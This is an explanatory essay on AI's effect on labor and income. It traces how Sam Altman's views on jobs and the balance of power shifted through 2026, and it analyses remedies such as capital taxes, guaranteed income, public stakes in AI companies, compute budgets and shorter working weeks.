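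Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, describes another constraint. Replacing office workers on that scale would take far more computing than those workers use now, which would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. The firm also argues that a lasting slump would require almost total replacement of workers, hardly any new investment and no response from the government. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that people would still spend money even in a radical deflation, because AI would give them such attractive things to buy.

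Imas worked out what a collapse in demand would take. In his model, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20. Everyone also does some baseline spending that doesn't depend on income. Output is

*Y* = *B* ÷ (1 − *m*)

where *B* is baseline spending and *m* is the average fraction of an extra dollar that people spend. If labor gets 60 percent of income, *m* is 0.62, and baseline spending of 38 gives an output of 100. Imas then cuts labor's share to 5 percent, which lowers *m* to 0.235. Prices fall 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. Output drops to about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

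The result is much milder with Citrini's numbers, in which labor's share falls from 56 to 46 percent. The same formula then gives a 15 percent drop in output if cheaper goods don't lead people to buy more, and no drop if cheaper goods raise baseline spending by about 17 percent.

This simple version of the model leaves out investment, which is its main weakness as a forecast. Imas told Patel that growth would turn negative only if the owners of capital didn't want to spend any more and their savings weren't invested either. He considers this very implausible. Citrini's story doesn't meet the second condition, because investment in data centers never slows.

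Debt is a more serious danger. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, rejects the scenario because lower prices would raise other people's real incomes and lead them to spend more. But he allows that if the people and companies that lose from AI owe a lot of money, they may cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He sees no evidence of this, though mortgages and software loans are central to Citrini's story. Deflation would add to the problem because debts are fixed in dollars. A household with a monthly income of $2,000 and debt payments of $500 spends a quarter of its income on debt. If its income falls to $1,500, that share rises to a third.

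Governments could respond to such a slump with existing tools. Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* argues that AI probably won't crash the economy and that "we know how to deal with it" if it does. A long collapse is therefore unlikely, provided politicians act in time.

The replies are much less reassuring about wages. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause", economist Robert Allen's name for a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. Something similar could happen with AI even if every objection to Citrini is correct. Owners would spend and invest their profits and GDP would grow, but workers could still go through years of what Altman called "a painful adjustment".

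## How Altman's account of AI and work has changed since 2021

Altman had been warning about AI's effect on labor and capital for five years when he spoke at the BlackRock summit. In his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", he predicted that as software learned to do more of people's work, even more power would "shift from labor to capital". Unless public policy adapted, he wrote, "most people will end up worse off than they are today". He proposed a public fund in response.

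The words "even more" imply that power was already moving toward owners in 2021. In March 2026, Altman described the present more favorably, as "somewhat of a power balance" that AI might upset. He was also less definite, replacing "will shift" with a sentence that began with "if".

### Warnings before the summit

In February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, Altman told Forbes that if AGI "really truly fully happens", he could imagine "all these ways that it breaks capitalism". He also said he loved capitalism but hoped people would find "a way better one" (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT*). In Bove's account, Altman was concerned with who would own AI and whether OpenAI's corporate structure would still work, not with wages.

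Altman came closest to his BlackRock remarks in a February 2025 essay, *Three Observations*. He wrote that "the balance of power between capital and labor could easily get messed up" and that this "may require early intervention". He was open to giving everyone a compute budget, but thought making intelligence as cheap as possible might often be enough. Altman had therefore volunteered the same worry 13 months before the summit, although Fortune and Futurism both used the word "admits" in their headlines about the event.

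Altman was also more careful about abundance in the essay than at the summit. He expected many goods to become cheap but the price of land to rise, perhaps dramatically. He wrote that life would "go on mostly the same in the short run" and that people would later find new things to do, which might not look much like today's jobs.

For the rest of 2025 he sounded more alarmed about employment. He said on his brother Jack's podcast that "a lot of jobs will go away", according to Moneywise's *Sam Altman says he was initially wrong about AI*. Fortune (2026) describes warnings from June 2025 that entry-level roles were at serious risk. In August he said that "some classes of jobs will totally go away", although *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the ‘luckiest’ kids in history* (Lichtenberg, 2025) also quotes him as saying that if he were graduating then, he would feel like "the luckiest kid in all of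 history".

Altman probably had about three months to reconsider his view of AI's effect on jobs. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* traces his criticism of companies that blame AI for layoffs to an interview with the broadcaster CNBC-TV18 at a summit in India in February 2026. TechRadar makes his change of mind look more abrupt. It places the criticism in May, along with his expectation that AI's real impact on jobs would "begin to be palpable" in the next few years, only days before he said he was delighted to have been wrong. February is the likelier date because The Next Web names the occasion.

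### From urgency to relief

On 6 April, less than four weeks after saying that nobody knew what to do, Altman took part in an online discussion of a policy blueprint that OpenAI had released that morning. In the transcript, OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), he calls the blueprint's proposals "early ideas to start a discussion" and expects the world to find much better ones. Adrien Ecoffet, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the blueprint, said the process had taken months, so some of Altman's colleagues were already writing proposals when he spoke at BlackRock. His remark there could still have been honest, because a company's early ideas are not a consensus answer.

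Altman still thought there was little time. He said that extremely capable models were "very close now" and that leaders make better decisions when they have longer to debate. The transcript mixes up some of the speakers, but it was almost certainly Altman who compared the moment to early 2020, when he walked through San Francisco in a mask and watched people crowd into bars as usual.

Seven weeks later, Altman was much calmer when he spoke by video to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney on 26 May. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report, quotes him as saying he was "delighted to be wrong". He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. He said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He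 no longer expected the "jobs apocalypse" that some AI companies talk about, though he said the risk he had warned of might still materialize.

Altman's explanation was that jobs have a "human part" that AI can't replace. He had let an AI answer his Slack messages and emails as "Sam's AI", then went back to answering some himself because people care about dealing with people. His experience is weak evidence about entry-level work, because people who write to a chief executive usually want that particular person's attention, while few customers care which claims clerk they deal with.

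Altman continued to discuss public ownership of AI companies after easing his forecast of job losses. In early June, he asked to meet Senator Bernie Sanders, who had just proposed that the public own half of companies such as OpenAI. According to *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026), Altman told Sanders that he also wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but couldn't support 50 percent. Fortune (2026) reports that he had already been privately pitching a government stake to Trump administration officials.

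In July he said on the podcast *Relentless* that technology repeatedly raises hopes of more leisure without fulfilling them, and that he didn't expect AI to change that. "I think we're all going to be much busier than we thought," he said, adding that people would complain but secretly be happy. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to...*, accuses tech leaders of promising to free workers, then promising instead to let them do more. The charge has some basis in Altman's case, because in *Three Observations* he had imagined a future in which people "have much more time to enjoy with our families".

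Altman discussed his timeline in an interview with the podcaster David Senra, released on 23 August. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports that he had expected disruption to come quickly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, but people kept doing the same things and buying from the same companies. "The economy just has so much inertia," he said, comparing it to the customers who kept going to Blockbuster after Netflix began mailing DVDs. He concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", but thought the slower transition would be smoother. He gave no new timeline and didn't specify which of OpenAI's forecasts were wrong.

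Altman also told Senra that he still handled his messages and inbox the old way, although he had AI tools that could do it better. He attributed this to habit, saying that something in his mind still treated such chores as "what it means to work". In May he had cited his return to answering messages as a sign that people value human contact. Both explanations could be right, because replying to a colleague is different from scrolling through an inbox. But it matters a lot to workers whether habit or a preference for human contact is protecting their jobs, because habits can fade, while the preference might last.

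### What stayed the same and what moved

| When | Pace and scale of job losses | Power and ownership | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Software does more and more of people's work | Power shifts further to capital | A public fund |
| February 2025 | Little change at first, large changes later | The balance could get "messed up" | Early intervention, perhaps a compute budget |
| March 2026 | A few painful years, then new things to do | The balance changes if people can't outwork a GPU | Nobody knows |
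| May and June 2026 | Fewer losses than he expected | The public should own part of AI companies | Public equity, below 50 percent |
| August 2026 | Slower than he expected | A few people could end up making all the decisions | Keep people in control of the future |

Altman has consistently held that cheap intelligence alone may not distribute its benefits fairly and that society has to make choices about it. He has also continued to believe that people will find new work. NE Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs* reports that he told The Indian Express that people who panicked about jobs during the Industrial Revolution were "shockingly wrong". They were wrong about the long run, but workers in 1800 had good reason to panic because they were living through the Engels' pause, when wages stagnated while output grew.

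Altman's forecasts of how quickly AI would change work have shifted back and forth. In February 2025 he expected gradual change, but he later spoke of whole classes of jobs disappearing, then of a painful few years, and finally of inertia. He also became less confident about a remedy. He had a specific plan in 2021 and none in March 2026, though he regained some confidence when he later backed public equity.

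Altman also changed what he meant by power. His March remark was about workers' leverage over their employers, while his interview with Senra was about the public and whoever controls AI. He told Senra that some people in the AI industry offer the public cures and cheap goods in exchange for its say over the future. He mocked this as a letter beginning "Dear peasants" and called it "a terrible sales pitch", because a few people would have huge wealth and power while everyone else got "a pretty good everything". He was directly objecting to the idea that high living standards would make up for lost power. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI...* (2026) also presents the interview as a warning about who will control the technology.

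By the autumn he was also talking about people losing power to AI itself. In a New York Times interview on 18 November, he said he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea". EconoTimes' short account of the interview, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, mentions neither jobs nor ownership.

### Whether fewer lost jobs would refute the March claim

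In his sentence about the GPU, Altman made a claim about power and did not forecast unemployment. In the earlier wage example, a poor AI substitute cut a worker's pay from $70,000 to $55,000 but the worker kept the job, so employment figures alone can't disprove that claim. Readers can easily confuse it with the one Altman withdrew in May, that he expected entry-level white-collar jobs to disappear quickly.

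His reasons for withdrawing that expectation matter more to the March claim than the number of jobs does. If customers and colleagues insist on dealing with a person, an employer gains little from an AI alternative. In the example, the employer's fallback would stay near $10,000 and the wage near $70,000. If the "human part" is large and lasting, Altman's condition would fail in many jobs and workers would keep their leverage.

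Inertia would protect workers only for a while. An employer that hasn't yet learned to use AI can't credibly threaten to manage without its staff, but it can once it has reorganized. The shift in power Altman described would still arrive, but late, giving governments more time to prepare. He has offered both explanations without saying how much weight he gives each.

Even if everyone becomes busier, as predicted, workers could still have little power. Steelworkers in the early 1920s were very busy and had very little. A better test of workers' power is whether pay in the jobs that AI can do holds up as the models improve. So far, base pay has held up for young workers.

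### Evidence or audience

On a charitable reading, Altman made a forecast, saw that it was failing and said so publicly. The evidence supported his change of view. The Next Web cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found no meaningful change through March 2026 in the mix of occupations or in how long people in highly exposed jobs stayed unemployed. He had also begun to doubt the headlines before May, having accused companies of AI washing in February. In Sydney, he retreated more from his 2025 warnings than from his remarks at BlackRock, where he had declined to be a "long-term jobs doomer".

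However, Reuters noted that Altman cited no jobs numbers in Sydney. Only eleven weeks earlier, he had predicted a painful few years, and the labor market had hardly changed since then.

The sceptical reading is that Altman changed his message because he had different people to persuade. OpenAI was then weeks away from filing confidentially for a share listing that Reuters had reported could value it at $1 trillion. Schneid (2026), in *Sam Altman Says AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ He Once Predicted Probably Won’t Happen*, discusses his change of tone alongside the listings planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. She quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who says that Americans view AI negatively and that it is hard to tell whether the industry has changed its forecasts or is "just trying to change the narrative".

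A stock market listing by itself is a weak explanation for the change. Schneid reports that OpenAI wants to raise its revenue from $25 billion to $280 billion by 2030, and investors might find that easier to believe if they expected AI to replace many employees. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, but in the same week its co-founder Chris Olah spoke of a "real possibility" that AI would displace labor "at very large scale", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). The comparison is imperfect, because Fortune counts Anthropic's chief executive among those who had retreated from such warnings.

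Altman's later comments don't read like a pitch to investors either. He told Senra that AI had not yet had its "iPhone moment" and blamed this mostly on "a product failure". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell* (Shontell, 2026) reports that in September he called OpenAI's own listing "ill-timed" because of safety concerns and said it would not happen until 2027. He also told Shontell he would stand up to his investors if he had to pause development.

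Voters and politicians are a more plausible audience than investors, because they can block data centers and regulate OpenAI. Altman needed their goodwill whether or not the company sold shares. The evidence available in May supported his claim that AI had eliminated fewer jobs than he expected, but it didn't justify much confidence that the losses would never come. He based that confidence mainly on his experience with Slack.

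## Proposals for sharing the income from AI

Proposals for sharing the income from AI already exist, so "I don't think anyone knows what to do" is false if it means that nobody has one. Altman himself published one in 2021 that included tax rates. Brookings lists others that American politicians and scholars have promoted, including more generous unemployment insurance, taxes on companies' use of AI, and public wealth funds, which are publicly owned investment funds whose returns go to citizens.

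If Altman meant that no proposal has general agreement, that was true in March and was still true in December. President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both want the public to own a share of the big AI companies, but they disagree about how large that share should be, whether the companies should have a choice, and what the money is for.

He could also have meant that nobody knows whether any of the remedies would work, which is partly true. Researchers have tested cash payments in a large trial, Alaska has paid residents a dividend from an oil fund for decades, and German workers have long had seats on company boards. But all this evidence comes from economies in which most people could earn a living from wages. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, says the ideas on its own list need more analysis and experimentation.

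The proposals also address different parts of the problem, and few of them do much about the power balance that Altman described:

| Proposal | Income | Ownership | Workers' bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher taxes on capital | Rises if the money goes to workers | No change | Little change |
| Tax on automated labor | Small change | No change | Rises a little, because replacing people costs more |
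| Cash payments | Rises | No change | Should rise, because people can hold out longer |
| Public wealth fund | Rises if the investments do well | Spreads to the public | Little change |
| Compute budget | Depends on the price of compute | Spreads if people get a share of capacity | Little change |
| Shorter working week | Same pay for fewer hours | No change | No change |
| Sectoral bargaining and board seats | May rise | No change | Rises |

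### What OpenAI proposed in April

OpenAI released a 13-page policy blueprint on 6 April 2026. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The company offered research grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models, to people who would develop the ideas further. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses.

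The economic half of the paper is broad. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, it also covers training vouchers, small grants for new businesses, a benefit for people who care for their families, and free or low-cost access to AI. OpenAI names itself among the firms in which the gains could concentrate. The main proposals are specific about the kind of policy and vague about amounts:

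| Proposal | What OpenAI specifies | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Public Wealth Fund | A stake for every citizen, invested in AI companies and in firms that use AI | Size, source of the money, management |
| Taxes | More from capital gains at the top, corporate income, AI-driven returns and automated labor | Rates, and what counts as automated labor |
| Shorter week | Trials of 32 hours at full pay, with output held constant | The incentive for employers to take part |
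| Emergency support | Extra benefits and cash that start automatically when the job market worsens | The trigger levels and the amounts |

*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* gives no timeline either. OpenAI says only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together how to provide the fund's initial money. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, points out that Altman had already suggested raising the money through a yearly levy of 2.5 percent of large companies' market value, payable in shares. OpenAI therefore did not lack ideas for funding it, and may have left out a figure because one would start an argument about who pays. Fortune (2026) reported that readers also questioned the company's motives.

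In an Axios interview about the paper, Altman returned to the subject of his BlackRock remarks. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, quotes him recounting a talk with a "senior Republican" who said that capitalism had depended on some balance between labor and capital, and that capital would now have "way too much leverage". Most of the paper's proposals would give workers money or time rather than leverage.

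### Moving taxes from wages to capital

The top federal tax rate is 40.8 percent on wages and 23.8 percent on long-term capital income, according to Americans for Tax Fairness' *Workers Are Taxed at a Higher Rate Than Wealthy Households*. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because companies pay a 21 percent tax on their profits before shareholders get anything. Out of $100 of profit, $79 is left after that tax, and a shareholder who then pays 23.8 percent keeps about $60. The combined rate is 39.8 percent, almost the same as on wages.

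But shareholders owe the second tax only when they receive a dividend or sell their shares. If AI doubles the value of a company, its founder can put off the tax on that gain for decades. The shift from wages to profits also hurts programs such as Social Security, which depends on a 12.4 percent payroll tax. Every $100 billion that moves from taxable wages to profits costs Social Security up to $12.4 billion a year, whatever happens to total tax revenue. The Next Web (2026) describes the threat to this revenue as one reason for OpenAI's proposal.

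The usual objection is that taxing capital discourages investment. The Tax Foundation found that the 2017 tax law's lower rates on capital and corporate income led to more investment and faster growth. Investment matters for workers because it helps keep wages rising as automation advances.

Whether a tax discourages investment depends on which profits the government taxes. Suppose investors will build a data center only if they expect to earn at least 10 percent a year, and one project would earn 11 percent. A 40 percent tax on the whole return leaves 6.6 percent, so they don't build it. If the tax applies only to the part above 10 percent, they keep 10.6 percent and the project goes ahead, while a project earning 25 percent would keep 19 percent. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Revisit 2017 Tax Law’s Trillion-Dollar Corporate Rate Cut in 2025* makes a version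 of this argument, quoting the economist Kimberly Clausing's view that companies' market power strengthens the case for the corporate tax.

OpenAI's phrase "sustained AI-driven returns" would fit a tax of this kind, but it is hard to decide what return investors needed. Someone who backs ten AI companies, nine of which fail, needs a very large return on the tenth, and a tax office looking only at the tenth would see a windfall.

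A tax on automated labor instead changes the employer's choice between a person and a machine. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 and an AI system that does the job equally well costs $62,000. The employer's 7.65 percent payroll tax raises the cost of the worker to $64,590, so the employer picks the machine even though the person is cheaper before tax. A tax of about 4 percent on the system would remove that advantage. If the system costs $20,000, however, the tax would have to be more than 220 percent to save the job. Such a tax can prevent the "so-so" automation that does workers the most harm for the least gain, but it can't sensibly stop automation that is far cheaper than workers.

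Deciding what the tax should apply to is also hard. A tax on tokens would fall on both a doctor who uses AI to read more scans and a company that replaces its call center with AI. Cutting the payroll tax would remove the same bias toward machines without anyone having to define automated labor, but the government would have to raise the lost revenue elsewhere.

Jackson and Kanik's July 2026 model, described earlier for its three groups of workers, suggests a less obvious target. Jackson and Kanik show that everyone can end up better off if the government taxes the workers who are needed to build AI and pays the proceeds to those AI can replace. The necessary rate depends on the goal. The following figures are invented, but they follow the pattern in the model, with two groups that each start with an income of 50:

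| Stage | Replaceable workers earn | AI builders earn | Tax on builders that restores the others' old income | Tax on builders that gives both groups the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| Early | 35 | 90 | 17% | 31% |
| Late | 25 | 250 | 10% | 45% |

A government that only wants to make up the losses needs a tax that rises at first and then falls, because the builders' incomes eventually grow much faster than the losses do. It could therefore cut taxes later while inequality widened. Sharing the gains equally requires a tax that keeps rising.

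In Jackson and Kanik's model, if a single company sells AI, its profits alone are at first too small to compensate displaced workers, because the workers lose income faster than the profits grow. Later the profits are enough. A government that relied on a profit tax to fund compensation would therefore be short of money in the years that Altman expected to be painful.

These results call for some caution because Jackson and Kanik assume that people work the same amount whatever the tax rate. Taxing engineers therefore does not reduce output in their model, but real engineers can work less or move abroad. The model also has no physical capital, so it cannot be used to compare a tax on wages with a tax on capital in general.

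### Cash payments and the trial Altman backed

A guaranteed income is a regular cash payment that people receive whether or not they work. Altman started a research project on the idea while he was running Y Combinator, and he helped pay for the project. It became OpenResearch, a nonprofit that ran one of the largest guaranteed-income trials in the United States.

Starting in late 2020, the trial gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 people, chosen at random from the same pool, got $50 a month for comparison. The participants lived in Texas and Illinois, were aged 21 to 40 when they joined, and had household incomes below three times the federal poverty line.

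Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues published the employment results in July 2024 as *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. The people who got $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, and their labor market participation was 2 percentage points lower. Their yearly income, not counting the payments, was about $1,500 lower, but they received $11,400 a year more in payments, so they were still about $9,900 ahead. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure.

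The payments reduced work, which is a fair criticism, but the reduction was a small part of a normal week, and people working less is less of a concern if AI can do the work. The results on job quality matter more for Altman's argument. Cash should raise bargaining power, because people with money coming in can refuse a bad offer and keep looking. But Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of participants' jobs and could rule out even small improvements. Three years of payments made people better off but didn't visibly help them get more from employers. A permanent payment might, since people may be unwilling to give up a job when they know the payments will end.

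The trial can't show what would happen if everyone got the money. Landlords might raise rents, for example, when all their tenants have an extra $1,000. It also didn't test a payment that has to replace the income from a lost career.

Cost is the biggest obstacle. The United States has about 270 million adults, so paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, nearly half of current federal spending. The government could reduce the net cost by taxing higher earners or by paying only people who lose their jobs. OpenAI's automatic emergency support takes the second approach. It's much cheaper, but it would miss two of the most likely harms from AI: graduates never getting a first job and workers keeping their jobs at lower pay.

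### The American Equity Fund

In his 2021 essay, Altman proposed a public fund called the American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5 percent of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute everything it received to adult citizens.

Altman put the value of American companies at about $50 trillion and of privately held land at about $30 trillion. The two levies would have raised $2 trillion, or $8,000 for each of an assumed 250 million adults. He expected both values to roughly double within a decade, which would raise the amount per adult to about $16,000. He lowered that estimate to about $13,500 a year because the land tax would reduce land prices.

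This plan changes ownership as well as income. If citizens kept their shares, a levy of 2.5 percent a year would give them about 22 percent of each large company after ten years. People who had never owned stock would begin to gain from a fall in labor's share of income.

A levy of 2.5 percent of the value of shares would take more than a third of the return if they return 7 percent a year, and half if they return 5 percent. Investors would pay less for such shares, and some would put their money in other countries. Altman answered that everyone would have a reason to want companies to do well. Companies could also pay by issuing new shares, without selling anything. The land tax is less exposed to these problems because it can't reduce the amount of land. It would also capture some of the income that moves to landowners as AI makes other things cheap, but it has since dropped out of the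 discussion.

### The talks about a public stake

OpenAI's April paper left open how to start a public wealth fund, but Altman was already discussing one method with the White House. On 5 June 2026, CNBC reported that Trump and OpenAI had been talking for more than a year about the government taking a stake in the company. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) relays CNBC's account that Altman first suggested the idea and thought the shares could seed the fund. The news site NOTUS had reported similar talks with other AI companies about voluntarily giving up shares.

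Trump confirmed his interest the same day, telling reporters that the American public could become "a partner". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, quotes him calling the idea "a partnership in this revolution". Tech Times reported in *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, but that Anthropic was staying out. On 22 June, Hale (2026) reported in *'It would make 'em rich'* that Trump was still pursuing stakes.

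Sanders wanted much more, and he wanted it to be compulsory. On 18 June he turned his call for a 50% public stake in the leading AI companies into a bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Fortune (2026) reports his argument that AI is built on the work of millions of people, including their emails and tweets. The bill would require a one-time transfer of half the companies' shares to a fund run by a seven-member commission. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) says the government would also get votes and seats on company boards. Large companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public got half of the AI business.

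On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake in the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) describes the talks as early. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1 to 5 percent. According to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), Altman's idea was for each leading AI company to give 5 percent.

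### What a stake would pay

Private investors valued OpenAI at $850 billion in June 2026. Five percent of that is $42.5 billion. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, the rate Sanders uses for his own fund, it would distribute about $2.1 billion, or $7.87 to each of 270 million adults.

The same calculation for larger stakes uses June valuations of $900 billion for Anthropic and $1 trillion for SpaceX, which owns xAI:

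| Stake | Value | Paid out each year at 5% | Per adult, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of OpenAI | $8.5 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.57 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.5 billion | $2.1 billion | $7.87 |
| 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | $137.5 billion | $6.9 billion | $25 |
| 50% of the same three | $1.4 trillion | $69 billion | $255 |
| The fund in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,296 |

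The last row uses the estimate in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office. Sanders would pay children too, which lowers the payment to just over $1,000 a person. A $7 trillion fund made up of half-stakes implies that the AI companies are worth $14 trillion, so most of the fund would have to come from companies other than the three in the table. The estimate also assumes that share prices would stay at current levels, although investors would probably pay less for companies about to lose half their shares.

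Even if the OpenAI stake rose tenfold in value, it would pay each adult only $79 a year. Supporters often compare the idea to Alaska's fund, which is worth $85 billion and pays each resident $1,000 to $3,000 a year, according to ImpactAlpha's *Joseph Blasi*. Without that increase, the OpenAI stake would be worth half as much as Alaska's fund and would be shared among more than 400 times as many people. A fund paying out 5 percent a year would need about $65 trillion to give every adult $1,000 a month.

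The Fulcrum objects that a one-time gift would be used up after ten years, and proposes that the government also borrow money to invest. The gift would run out only if the fund sold the shares and spent the proceeds, which would provide about $16 per adult each year for a decade. Borrowing would make the fund larger but would be profitable only if the shares earned more than the interest, and taxpayers would bear any loss.

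The best argument for a stake is that it pays most when people most need it. The shares should be worth far more if AI replaces many workers than if it replaces few, in which case they may disappoint but wages will be fine. This works only if the companies in the fund are the ones that profit. Competition among AI companies could pass nearly all the gains to their customers, or chipmakers could take them. OpenAI's own paper allows for this by proposing a fund that also invests in firms that use AI. A fund holding only OpenAI shares would be a bet that OpenAI keeps enough market power to charge high prices.

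A government stake also wouldn't necessarily make AI companies pay for the disruption they cause, because policymakers would still have to agree on how to use the money (Fortune, 2026). Sanders wants it to fund health care, education and housing as well as cash payments. PYMNTS expects Republicans to prefer tax cuts.

### The missing law and the conflict of interest

Stan (2026) notes in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism exists for either plan. The Trump administration had already taken stakes in companies such as Intel and IBM. It got its Intel shares by converting grants that the government owed the company. OpenAI would get no grant in return for its shares, and someone would need authority to hold them and pay out the returns. If the money went to the Treasury, Congress would have to approve every payment. A separate fund would need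 rules about who controls it, and PYMNTS expects a fight over that too.

Sanders's bill would provide a mechanism for sharing the income, but the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned that companies or shareholders could challenge a compulsory transfer of shares as unconstitutional. In an article published by the LPE Project, the scholars behind the bill's central idea defend the transfer as a tax that companies pay in shares. They warn that the alternative may be corrupt private deals between the companies and the government.

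A government that owns part of an AI company has a conflict of interest, because it also has to regulate the company. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) and *How public good can trump private profit* (Blueprint for Free Speech) both raise this problem. Suppose a new safety rule would cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent. A government with 5 percent of the company would lose $4.25 billion, and one with half would lose $42.5 billion. A 5 percent stake may be too small to corrupt a regulator, but it would also do little for the public.

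The government already has an interest in every company's profits because it taxes them, but the corporate tax applies to OpenAI and its rivals alike. A government that owned shares in OpenAI and not in Anthropic would gain by steering contracts to OpenAI, or by writing rules that new competitors couldn't afford to follow. Altman's suggestion that all the leading companies give 5 percent would reduce this favoritism among them, but the government would still be tempted to protect them from other competitors.

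The Hoover Institution argues that building up public wealth is easier than creating an institution that can manage it without political interference. An independent fund with no say over the companies would help limit that interference. Sanders would deliberately give up some of this independence so that the public could stop harmful uses of AI from inside the companies. Board members who can block a product will attract political pressure, so it's hard to give the public this power and keep the fund independent.

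Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) proposes that governments build AI themselves instead. Its example is Apertus, a Swiss public model that performs well below OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but is much more transparent. A good public model would hold down prices by giving customers an alternative, but it wouldn't raise the pay of workers whom AI can replace.

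As of July, according to the Congressional Research Service, nobody had published details of Trump's talks with the companies. Trump was still interested on 1 November, when *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) discussed the idea alongside fears that falling AI shares would lead to a government rescue. By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the administration had announced a transfer of shares, and Sanders's bill had not become law. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

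### A compute budget for everyone

Altman has also suggested giving people computing power instead of money. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, he imagined "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of a future model's computing capacity and could use it, sell it or donate it to research. He raised the idea again in *Three Observations* in 2025.

If people can sell their slice, it is a cash payment whose value depends on the price of compute. If each adult got 100 GPU-hours a year, those hours would be worth $5,000 at $50 an hour and $500 at $5 an hour. As the earlier example of comparative advantage showed, the same fall in price would lower the most an employer would pay a person for work a GPU can do. So a fixed number of hours would lose value just when wages came under downward pressure.

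A fixed share of all computing capacity would hold its value better, because the number of hours it provides would grow as the price fell. It would be close to owning part of the data centers, and it would raise the same dispute about who gives up their share. Giving people compute instead of cash makes the most sense if AI becomes so scarce that companies ration it and money alone can't buy it. Altman wants to prevent that scarcity by building more computing capacity.

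### Shorter working weeks

OpenAI wants employers and unions to try a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and "hold output and service levels constant", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. If the trial works, they would make the change permanent, and workers could take the time saved as a shorter week or save it up as paid leave.

To produce the same output in 32 hours instead of 40, workers must produce 25 percent more per hour. If their weekly pay stays the same, their hourly pay also rises by 25 percent, and labor's share of the firm's output does not change. If the employer instead kept the 40-hour week at the same weekly pay, output would rise by 25 percent and labor's share would fall by a fifth. The shorter week therefore lets workers take their part of the gain as time off.

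Across the whole economy, a 25 percent gain in productivity would take more than nine years at the latest annual growth rate of 2.4 percent, and workers would have to go without a real raise during that time. AI might shorten the wait in offices that use it heavily, but hospital staff and electricians can't easily do five days' work in four. The firms that join trials would also tend to be those that can make the change most easily.

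A more basic problem is that employers who can readily replace their staff have little reason to share the gain. Steel companies ended the twelve-hour day when they came under pressure to do so. The incentives OpenAI proposes could be enough for a trial, but a permanent change would probably need a law or workers strong enough to insist on it.

### Bargaining for a whole industry

In sectoral bargaining, unions and employers agree on pay and conditions for a whole industry instead of one employer at a time. If one law firm promises to keep its junior staff, rivals that replace theirs with AI can undercut it. An agreement that covers every firm removes that disadvantage.

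It can't restore all the lost pay if, as in the earlier wage example, a poor AI substitute has left the two sides with less to divide. To recover more, a union has to bargain over the use of AI itself, which makes the employer's alternative worse.

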